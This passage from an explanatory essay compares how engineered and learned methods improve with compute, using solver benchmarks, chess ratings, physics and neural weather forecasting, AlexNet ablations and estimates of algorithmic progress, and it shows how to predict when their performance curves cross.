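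The averages also show why there is no single correct way to split the gain between hardware and code. Starting from 53 problems, new hardware alone added 27 and new code alone added 41, but the two together added 138, so 70 of the added problems needed both. Thompson, Ge and Manso's accounting would credit much of that joint gain to compute, while a programmer might credit it to the code.

New solvers also gained far more from the faster computer than old ones did, 97 problems against 27. Better engineering raised the curve and made it steeper over this range. The old solvers' gains varied widely. Grasp, from 1996, went from solving 73 problems to 76, an almost flat curve, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

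Fichte and colleagues chose problems that old solvers had some chance of solving, and they warn that other collections might give different results. Modern solvers may also be better suited to modern computers than to old ones. For example, the winner of a 2019 competition solved fewer problems on the old computer than either of the other two new solvers.

### Optimization solvers from 2001 to 2020

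Airlines, factories and power companies use *linear programs* to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. A *mixed-integer* program is harder to solve because some quantities, such as the number of aircraft, must be whole numbers. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran the best solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer. To measure the hardware gain separately, they also ran old code on an old Pentium III.

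| | Faster hardware | Better code | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | about 20 times | about 9 times | about 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programs | about 20 times | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |

Hardware contributed more than code for linear programs, but less for mixed-integer ones. These averages cover only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. On one standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even when given 24 hours for each on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

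Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that the old code solved in more than two hours but less than 24, so a twelvefold increase in running time added few solutions. This is the best example here of an engineered curve that flattens. The programs ran 20 times faster on problems they could already solve, but they could solve hardly any new ones. People then made more problems solvable by writing better code.

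Koch and colleagues could get a speed-up factor anywhere from 37 to 8,125 from the same runs by changing the time limit and the penalty for an unsolved problem. Other estimates of progress are much higher than theirs. Their factor of 50 in 20 years is 22% a year, whereas *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers on fixed hardware doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The two figures cover different problems and partly different years. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on some of Koch and colleagues' test problems, which would make even the 22% figure too high.

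Hardware changes can also help one method more than another. Graphics processors had greatly sped up neural networks, but as of 2020 none of the leading solvers used them, because the solvers' calculations involve tables consisting mostly of zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), however, describes increasingly effective use of graphics processors for linear programs.

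Not every engineered method has improved this much. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of 113 computing problems by Sherry and Thompson. For 30–43% of the problems, better algorithms brought gains at least as large as those from faster chips. For around half, the algorithms had barely improved.

### Why slopes are hard to compare

Engineered systems often improved steadily as computers got faster, although some old programs stalled. The crossing-curves model allows for this improvement as long as the learned curve rises faster. It is therefore useful to compare how much each method gains per unit of compute, although the result can depend on the scale of measurement.

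Elo is already a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write a player's rating as 400·log10(strength), where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies strength by 10^(242/400), or about four. Thompson, Ge and Manso's straight line in Elo is the same thing as a power law in strength:

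strength ∝ compute^0.605

Their finding that exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains is thus partly a result of measuring those gains in Elo. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about learned game players, and adds that strength can grow without limit while the share of games won can't exceed 100%.

The table follows one imaginary chess program that gains 242 points with every tenfold increase in compute and always plays the same opponent.

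| Compute | Rating relative to opponent | Expected score | Share of points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −484 | 6% | 94% |
| 10 | −242 | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | +242 | 80% | 20% |
| 10,000 | +484 | 94% | 6% |

Elo rises steadily, but expected score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the error in the crossing-curves formula is the share of points lost, the slope is 0.07 over the first tenfold increase in compute and 0.53 over the last. Two programs with the same slope in Elo can therefore have very different slopes in error, just because one started further behind.

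The straight line can't be a general law for drilling, because a success rate can't go above 100%. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 tenfold increases. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, the success rate would have risen by 228 points. The line may still describe a limited range of the data.

Changing the scale used to measure playing strength can change the slopes of the curves but not where they cross, because two programs that play equally well have the same Elo rating and the same expected score against any third player. The comparison works only if both methods do the same task with the same kind of compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that learned players of the board game Hex gained 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute until they approached perfect play. That is twice the figure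 for chess programs, but Hex is a simpler game, and the chess figure is for compute used during play.

Hippke's first test includes a fairer comparison, between Stockfish 8 and Leela Chess Zero, a program with a neural network, at various speeds. Leela reached a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a Pentium 200, a typical 1990s processor, while Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with half the compute. Leela also lost strength faster as the machine got slower, yet programs of its type could beat hand-built ones on modern hardware. The crossing-curves model predicts this pattern when running compute is on the horizontal axis. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, though, because neural networks run poorly on machines without graphics processors.

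According to *PAWN* (2026), AlphaZero, a learned system, replaced Stockfish as the strongest chess program in the late 2010s. Stockfish kept its hand-built search and regained the lead in 2020 by adding a learned evaluation to it.

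## Weather forecasting, where both methods kept improving

Thompson, Ge and Manso also studied weather forecasting, where learned models have recently overtaken a hand-built method that was still improving. Forecasters have checked their predictions against the actual weather for decades, and researchers have published compute figures for both kinds of model.

### Solving equations on a grid

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. Starting from an estimate of current conditions, it uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how every cell changes over a short time step. It repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

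Smaller grid cells make the forecast more accurate, but doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes about eight times the compute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a leader in the field, shrank its cells from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. At that rate, this change alone multiplied the compute by almost 13,000. Many forecasters want 1 km cells with more vertical levels and variables, which would multiply the compute by another 2,000.

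Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting points, as an *ensemble*. This can multiply the compute required by another 50 to 100.

### What compute bought in the United States

Thompson, Ge and Manso compared the errors in US temperature forecasts with the power of the government's weather computers. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Their fitted lines for forecasts three and five days ahead are

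three days: error = 5.00 − 0.33·log10(compute)

five days: error = 5.94 − 0.33·log10(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a drop of a third of a degree in forecast error. The fitted line for three-day forecasts explains 94% of the variation in error.

The two lines also show how much more compute it takes to forecast further ahead with the same accuracy. At any level of compute, the five-day forecast is 0.94 degrees worse than the three-day one. Closing that gap takes about 2.85 tenfold increases in compute, or roughly 26 times the compute for each extra day. US weather computing grew by about 48% a year, so a 26-fold increase took a little over eight years. This is close to forecasters' rule of thumb that each decade adds about one day of useful forecast.

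As with chess, the line also reflects other improvements, here satellites, other observations and better code. The compute figures describe the capacity of the whole computer system, not the operations used for one forecast. The line can't continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero three-day error after about nine more tenfold increases in compute, and some error will always remain in a chaotic atmosphere.

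### How a network learns to forecast

A typical learned model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, the model runs 40 times, with each prediction used as the input to the next run.

The training examples usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's record of past weather. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022, on a grid of about a million points. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, which means ECMWF ran a physics model over past decades and repeatedly corrected it with observations from the time. The model fills in the weather at points where nobody measured it.

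Some of the first neural networks for weather forecasting had a grid spacing of roughly 500 km, according to a timeline from ECMWF (2026). They predicted only the height at which air pressure falls to about half its value at sea level. In 2020 the WeatherBench benchmark gave researchers a shared dataset and set of measures. FourCastNet, which had a much finer grid, then came close to the accuracy of physics models. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, both published in 2023, were more accurate than the physics models.

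ECMWF put its own learned model, the AIFS, into daily use on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics model. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS outperformed the physics model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. An ensemble version followed in July. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports that both versions beat their physics counterparts on most measures, at the surface and higher in the atmosphere.

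The physics model was still improving when the learned models overtook it. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* records a 10% reduction in the physics ensemble's errors for temperature and wind near the ground, although its rain forecasts improved by only 0.5–1%.

### The cost of training and running

Subramanian and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast took about 10^21 operations, over about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. Their own model, a plain transformer with few weather-specific features, matched GraphCast and beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics model using about 8 × 10^19 operations, roughly a twelfth as many as GraphCast. The main part of its training took about six hours on 32 chips of a similar generation. Training time fell by much more than the number of operations because GraphCast's design uses such chips inefficiently.

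Once trained, the plain network produces a ten-day forecast in 32 seconds on one chip. If a physics forecast uses 1,000 times as much energy, as ECMWF found for the AIFS, about 22 forecasts would save as much energy as the network's main training run used, and one ensemble often contains 50 forecasts. The calculation leaves out the researchers' trial runs and the compute ECMWF used to make ERA5.

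Built-in knowledge still helped in some cases. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes added layers that keep some outputs within physical limits and substantially improve rain forecasts.

### Scaling curves for weather networks

In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five model designs under the same conditions and measured how fast each model's error fell as it processed more data.

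| Model | Year | Parameters | Slope against data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 2024 | 1.3 billion | 0.51 |
| AIFS | 2024 | 255 million | 0.46 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2023 | 276 million | 0.43 |
| GraphCast | 2023 | 37 million | 0.36 |
| SFNO | 2023 | 433 million | 0.34 |

The parameter counts are those of the published models, but Yu and colleagues also trained other sizes. The curves for GraphCast and Aurora cross. GraphCast had the lowest error after 30 terabytes of training data, but Aurora had overtaken it by 100 terabytes.

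These slopes are much steeper than the one for physics models, but they don't establish that learned models gain more from compute. The error in physics forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees over the 8.5 tenfold increases in compute that the fitted line implies, which is a power-law slope of about 0.034. Yu and colleagues measured squared error, which doubles the slope, so their comparable figures are 0.17 to 0.26. They also tested predictions six hours ahead, not three days, and plotted error against data instead of compute.

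Subramanian and colleagues plotted their network's error against training compute. When they chose the best model size for each budget, error fell steadily as compute rose from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 operations. They then extended the curve and tested it by training two larger models, with about 5 and 37.5 times the largest earlier budget. Both had higher errors than the curve predicted.

The most likely reason is a shortage of data. The two models went through the training record about 6 and 14 times, and the larger one began to overfit. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between its training error and its error on new weather, but didn't bring the model back to the predicted curve. Under the fitted formula, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about seven times as many training samples. The network trained on 38 years of weather, and each new year adds less than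 3% to that.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes are a harder test because forecasters must predict both the storm's path, which depends on air currents across the globe, and its strength, which depends on small-scale processes near its centre. Physics-based forecasts have typically used coarse global models for the path and finer local ones for the strength.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext model predicts both. Its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, reports tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, WeatherNext's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade.

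The model works from data on a 28 km grid, although forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required much finer detail. Google DeepMind says how the network does so well without that detail is still an open question. A physics model would need about 1,000 times the compute to make its grid ten times finer in each dimension. The network produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's chips, and in 2026 the company increased its ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000.

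*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports live forecast scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It only matched them on storm strength, where HCCA, a method that blends several models and corrects their biases, did best. The comparison left out both of ECMWF's models, including the leading European physics forecast.

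When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would move towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted a path towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is much weaker evidence than a season's scores, but it illustrates how the difference between forecasts can affect people on the coast.

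### Where physics models still have an advantage

Some learned models predict storm strength poorly. Lowry describes the AIFS's forecasts of hurricane strength in 2025 as worse than using averages from past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues found in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength.

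Part of the problem comes from training. If a storm could end up in either of two places, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will do best by predicting a weak storm in both. Subramanian and colleagues found that training a network over several forecast steps at once lowered its average error but blurred the fine detail. Using a different measure of error preserved the detail.

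Researchers can therefore reduce this weakness in learned methods. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a network with a changed final stage of training predicted storm strength about as well as the physics model, and better beyond 36 hours. Lowry reports that a correction by Maier-Gerber and colleagues cut the AIFS's errors in storm strength to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. As of September 2026, the correction covered only the single forecast, not the ensemble that hurricane forecasters rely on more.

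Several studies had also found physics models better at predicting record-breaking weather, which learned models may never have seen in training. But when Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, the learned ones were better at forecasting extreme heat, including records, in every region and at every lead time tested. They argue that earlier studies compared single forecasts with different aims. A physics model's single forecast represents one possible outcome, while a network's may represent an average of possible outcomes, which will rarely be a record.

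Wessel and colleagues confirmed their results with weather station measurements. This matters because a test that treats reanalysis as the truth could favour networks trained on it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also adjusts for the different aims of single forecasts and finds GraphCast and another network, FuXi, more informative than the physics model in most settings. Its tests cover pressure, temperature, wind and rain.

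An individual learned model's forecasts can also change sharply from one run to the next. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists still have to judge which models to trust for a given storm and how to blend them.

### A learned method that depends on its rival

Brown also points out that physics models built the baseline on which the AI models trained. This dependence continues after training. The AIFS replaces the physics model's forecast, but it starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which ECMWF makes before each forecast by combining new observations with a recent physics forecast.

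The latest ensemble version of the AIFS trained first on ERA5 and then, according to ECMWF, on the centre's operational estimates from 2018 to 2024. ECMWF therefore had to adapt the AIFS when it upgraded its physics system in May 2026. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports some loss of accuracy, mainly in temperatures near the ground, though the loss was less evident in comparisons with observations. ECMWF launched the two upgrades together so that the AIFS could also benefit from improvements to the physics system.

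In weather forecasting, a better physics system can improve the learned model's training data and starting conditions, so progress in the engineered method can also shift the learned method's curve. The crossing-curves formula omits this effect because it treats the two methods as independent.

A network can beat the kind of physics model that made its training data because observations repeatedly corrected the reanalysis it learns from. The reanalysis therefore contains information about what the atmosphere did, not just what a physics model would have predicted, and the network can learn from those corrections. When a physics model runs freely into the future, it gets no corrections, and errors from its limited grid build up.

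### Which resource carried the learned models past

The learned models needed far less compute to run than the physics models. If ECMWF cut its physics model's compute a thousandfold, roughly matching the AIFS's energy saving, the model's 9 km cells would grow to 90 km under the eightfold rule. On the US line, a thousandfold cut would add one degree Fahrenheit to the error.

Training compute seems to have mattered less by the time of the takeover. GraphCast used about 10^21 operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the largest language models of the time used, and a simpler network needed far fewer than GraphCast. More compute helped researchers move from 500 km grids to grids with a million points. But neither scaling study retrains an early network on the later grid with a later budget, so they can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better designs.

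Data was essential, but its growth can't explain the timing either. WeatherBench and GraphCast were published only three years apart, too short a time to add much to a record going back to 1979. The biggest change in those years was in how researchers used the record, with finer grids, new network designs and better training methods.

Which method leads may also depend on how each one's main constraint changes. A physics model can keep gaining from finer grids if forecasters have the computing power to run them. A network trained only on ERA5 gains less and less from extra compute as it trains repeatedly on the same decades of weather. Subramanian and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of Earth data, which would let them test whether the diminishing gains come from the network or from the limited record.

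## Moving along a curve and shifting it

Researchers can run two experiments to separate the effects of resources and method in any takeover. They can run the old learned method, such as an early weather network, with the later compute and data to see how far resources alone would have moved it along its curve. They can also run the new learned method with the old compute and data to see how much the change of method shifted the curve. If neither version beats the engineered method, the takeover needed both the extra resources and the new method.

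### How a small shift replaces a lot of compute

In the opening example, the learned method's error is 0.8·C^(−0.1), the engineered method's is 0.4·C^(−0.05), and the curves cross at 2^20, or about 1,050,000, times the starting compute. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the learned method's starting error from 0.8 to 0.6. The crossing moves to

(0.6/0.4)^(1/0.05) = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

times the starting compute, so a 25% cut in error brings it forward 315-fold.

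With a slope of 0.1, the old learned method needs (0.8/0.6)^10, or about 18, times the compute to match the new one at any fixed level of error. The crossing moves by a much larger factor, 315, because the engineered method improves with compute too. At the new crossing, the new learned method and the engineered method both have an error of 0.267. The old learned method would reach that error at 59,000 times the starting compute, but by then the engineered method's error would be 0.231.

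The table applies the test to this example, assuming that compute grew 10,000-fold while researchers developed the new algorithm.

| Error | Starting compute | 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered method | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Old learned method | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| New learned method | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The learned method overtakes the engineered one only with both the new algorithm and the extra compute, so a historian could truthfully describe either one as necessary for the takeover.

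### AlexNet and the hand-built features

The best-known case of a learned method overtaking engineered ones in computer vision came in the 2012 ImageNet competition. *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) gives AlexNet's top-five error as 16%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls AlexNet's basic design strikingly similar to that of LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network from the 1990s. AlexNet had more layers and a different *activation function*, the simple function that a network applies to each number it passes between layers. LeNet used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, which can make training very slow. AlexNet used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its other main techniques were data augmentation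 and dropout, which both reduce overfitting.

The resources had grown too. ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images, although teams using hand-designed features also had them. According to Thompson and colleagues, AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. Without the 35-fold speed-up these processors provided by 2012, the same run would have taken about six months.

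In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) trained a slightly reduced version of AlexNet on smaller images and changed one thing at a time. This is close to rerunning the 2012 contest with each ingredient removed, which nobody did. They measured the share of images for which the network's first guess was right.

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
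|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| tanh, an older activation function, instead of ReLU | 40.1% |
| 400,000 training images instead of 1.2 million | 39.3% |
| 200,000 training images | 30.5% |
| Layers half as wide | 41.6% |
| Layers a quarter as wide | 25.6% |
| Layers twice as wide | 53.3% |
| Several later techniques together | 53.0% |

Going back to tanh lowered accuracy about as much as throwing away two-thirds of the images. The later techniques raised accuracy about as much as doubling the network's width, without increasing the compute needed to run it. Doubling the width takes roughly four times the compute, because the compute for most layers grows with the square of their width.

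Mishkin and colleagues also tried the sigmoid, and the network never began to learn. Extra compute would have helped it little. Besides ReLU, one remedy was batch normalization, a later technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. With it, the sigmoid network reached 47.5%.

AlexNet therefore needed new methods as well as data and compute to perform as it did. It is less clear whether it needed all of them to win, because it won by ten percentage points. The experiments also include no hand-designed system, which would itself have done worse with fewer images.

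### A 1989 network with modern methods

A smaller experiment comes closer to the full test. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. The original images appear to be lost, so he used similar ones, and he tried old and new methods with two amounts of data.

| Error on new digits | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
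|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Modern methods, developed over 33 years of research, cut the error by 61% on the original amount of data, while nearly seven times as much data cut it by only 33% with the old methods. The modern version went through the images 80 times instead of 23, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe the gain from methods as needing no additional compute. But Karpathy found that extra passes alone barely helped the original network.

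Some famous innovations gave little or no benefit in such a small network. Replacing tanh with ReLU brought no substantial gain by itself, though it added seven points in Mishkin and colleagues' much larger network. A miniature vision transformer with about the same number of parameters and the same compute did worse than the convolutional network.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown trained later image networks only until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as much compute on each pass. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times more efficient.

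The figure of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stopped and on the accuracy used for comparison. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times. AlexNet's accuracy is also easy to match, both for later networks and for older ones with more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published ImageNet results and estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and about every three weeks for 88%. The halving time was shorter for 88% because early methods would have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it, if they could reach it at all.

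Other estimates come from statistical analyses of many published models. In the 2020 version of their survey, Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to the ImageNet regression and found that three years of improvements in methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) based its estimate on results from 231 language models.

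| Estimate | Task | Time for better methods to halve the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching AlexNet | 16 months |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet | about 11 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 9 months (4 to 25) |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 8 months (5 to 14) |

These rates are fast, but the amount of compute used grew faster. Ho and colleagues calculate that from 2014 to 2023 better methods improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving in compute.

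As with the SAT solvers, compute's share of the improvement depends on which change comes first. In the example above, the learned method's error falls from 0.80 to 0.24. Compute accounts for 86% of the fall if it grows first, and 64% if the new algorithm comes first. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, a method from game theory called the *Shapley value*, which would attribute 75% of the fall to compute here.

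Using this method, they attribute 65% of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, to better algorithms and 35% to compute. From AlexNet to a very large vision transformer from 2022, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains in language modelling to larger models and datasets. All these figures describe progress among neural networks, mostly after those networks had overtaken engineered methods.

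"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates can also include better data. Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether later models needed less text because their algorithms improved or because the text did. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han separated the two effects by training old and new model designs on old and new collections of text. The new data mattered more, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models between 2019 and 2024 was much less important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress may come from data quality. Better filtering of the text shifts a method's curve, while adding more of the same text moves the method along it. The filter may be a learned model too.

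### The transformer's growing advantage

Ho and colleagues' main formula assumes that a better method saves the same multiple of compute at every scale, so it lowers the curve without changing its slope. Versions of the formula with changing slopes fitted the published results almost as well, so those results can't show whether the assumption is right. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by training old and new designs themselves.

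They compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps all the tokens in the passage available and learns which earlier ones to use for each prediction. It can also process all positions in a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors.

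Their measure of error is the *loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 means a typical probability of about 0.5%, and a loss of 4.4 about 1.2%. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.9 for both designs and fitted power laws to the loss above it, with C as the number of training operations:

LSTM: 39.7·C^(−0.067)

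transformer: 86.2·C^(−0.093)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The fitted slopes imply that this ratio grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the ratio.

The lines for these two learned methods also cross, at roughly 10^13 operations. That is a thousandth of the smallest amount of compute that Gundlach and colleagues used in their fits, so the location is only a guess. Ho and colleagues do cite studies in which older designs were more efficient than transformers at small scales.

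Most other innovations helped by about the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four later improvements, including newer activation functions and ways of marking word order. Its slope was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. The gains also overlapped, so the measured saving from all the changes since the LSTM was 7.9-fold at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

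At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold reduction in compute, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. Ho and colleagues' figure was 22,000-fold. At 2023 compute levels, around 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated total was 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text contributed another factor of 3.7. Both changes matter more at large scale.

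That total rests on a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. If the curves kept their measured values at 10^16 operations but the gap between their slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have published little on how to scale LSTMs. Sennrich and Zhang's retuned translation system showed that the right settings can matter a great deal. The growth of the transformer's advantage within the measured range is better supported than any figure for 2023.

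### Why compute and methods have no fixed shares

When a new method changes the slope, the amount of compute it saves depends on the scale. Suppose an old and a new learned method both start at an error of 0.8, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.10. At the starting compute, the new method saves nothing. When the new method uses 10,000 times the starting compute, the old method needs ten times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error. At 100 million times the starting compute, it needs a hundred times as much.

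The order of the changes now affects compute's share of the improvement, even on a logarithmic scale, where order wouldn't matter if the new method only lowered the starting level. If compute grows 10,000-fold first, the old method's error falls from 0.80 to 0.38, and switching methods then lowers it to 0.32. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80% of the improvement. If researchers switch methods first, the error stays at 0.80 until compute grows, so compute accounts for all of the improvement. The Shapley average of the two shares is 90%, but it is a convention for dividing credit and would not predict what happens if either change stops.

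The effect on the crossing is much larger. The old learned method would overtake the opening example's engineered method at about 11 billion times the starting compute, and the new one would do so at about a million times.

Even the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models' method grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers. The 63% growth comes from larger compute budgets rather than a stream of new ideas, because the transformer's steeper slope widens its lead over the LSTM as compute increases.

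### Compute as a tool for finding methods

The test treats compute and methods as separate causes, but each can lead to the other. Thompson and colleagues suggest that finding better algorithms may require more computing power. For example, trying ten variants of AlexNet one after another would have taken about two months on its graphics processors, and about five years without their speed-up. Running AlexNet's design on older computers would show how well it performed there, but not whether anyone using those computers would have found it.

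Methods also affect how much compute developers can use. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved performance as much as using about seven times the compute would have, with a range from 3 to 46 times. They note that this estimate may be too low if the design also made it easier to use much more compute. In that case, some of the progress they attribute to compute depended on the transformer.

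Innovations that change the slope are especially hard to find on small machines. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals at small scale and better at large scale, so researchers without enough compute might discard it. Someone who had tried Karpathy's miniature vision transformer in 1989 would have had good reason to keep the convolutional network.

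## Predicting the date of a crossover

The crossing-curves model would be more useful if it could predict when a learned method will take over, not just that it eventually will. To estimate the date, a forecaster fits a curve to each method's results so far, solves for the compute at which the curves meet, and uses a growth rate for compute to convert that amount into a date.

### From two curves to a date

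If neither method has an error floor, combining the crossover formula with a doubling time gives

years to crossing = T · log2(A_learned / A_engineered) / (a_learned − a_engineered)

T is the number of years compute takes to double. In the opening example, the learned method starts with twice the error, so the logarithm is 1. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.05, so the crossing is 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = 20 doublings away.

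The formula divides by the gap between the slopes, which is half the learned slope. A 10% error in the learned slope therefore causes a 20% error in the gap. The table shows the effect at two growth rates. The faster, tenfold a year, is the rate Thompson and colleagues give for the largest deep learning systems between 2012 and 2019.

| Change to the opening example | Compute at the crossing (multiple of the start) | Years if compute doubles every two years | Years if compute grows tenfold a year |
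|---|---|---|---|
| Learned slope 0.11 | about 100,000 | 33 | 5.0 |
| None (learned slope 0.10) | about 1 million | 40 | 6.0 |
| Learned slope 0.09 | about 34 million | 50 | 7.5 |
| Engineered slope 0.10 with a floor of 0.2 | about 59,000 | 32 | 4.8 |
| Learned method has a floor of 0.05 | about 3.5 billion | 63 | 9.5 |

Changing the learned slope from 0.09 to 0.11 changes the compute at the crossing by a factor of more than 300. The date changes much less, by 17 years at the slower growth rate and 2.5 at the faster one, because compute that doubles steadily soon grows by a large factor. If both slopes are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the crossing could take anywhere from 29 to 67 years at the slower rate. When the uncertainty about the slopes is larger than the gap between them, as it was for Brehmer and colleagues' two networks, the curves may never cross, so there is no latest possible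 date.

The floors in the last two rows would be hard to notice early on, because each changes its method's error by less than 2% after a tenfold increase in compute. Yet at the slower rate, one floor brings the crossing forward by eight years and the other delays it by 23.

The predicted date depends even more on the growth rate of compute than on the slopes, and past growth is a poor predictor of future growth. Thompson and colleagues point out that much of the tenfold annual growth came from running more machines for longer. In 2019, NoisyStudent trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips, using at least 500 times as many chip-days as AlexNet. Costs rise with chip-days, so budgets limit how long such growth can last. If tenfold growth lasted four years and compute then doubled every two years, the crossing in the opening example would come after about 17 years instead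 of six.

All these dates assume that nobody improves either method. The new algorithm in the previous section, which cut the learned method's starting error by a quarter, would reduce the 40 years to 23.

### How well a single curve extrapolates

Researchers have tested the first step of the recipe since at least 1994, when Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training. They assumed that with n examples

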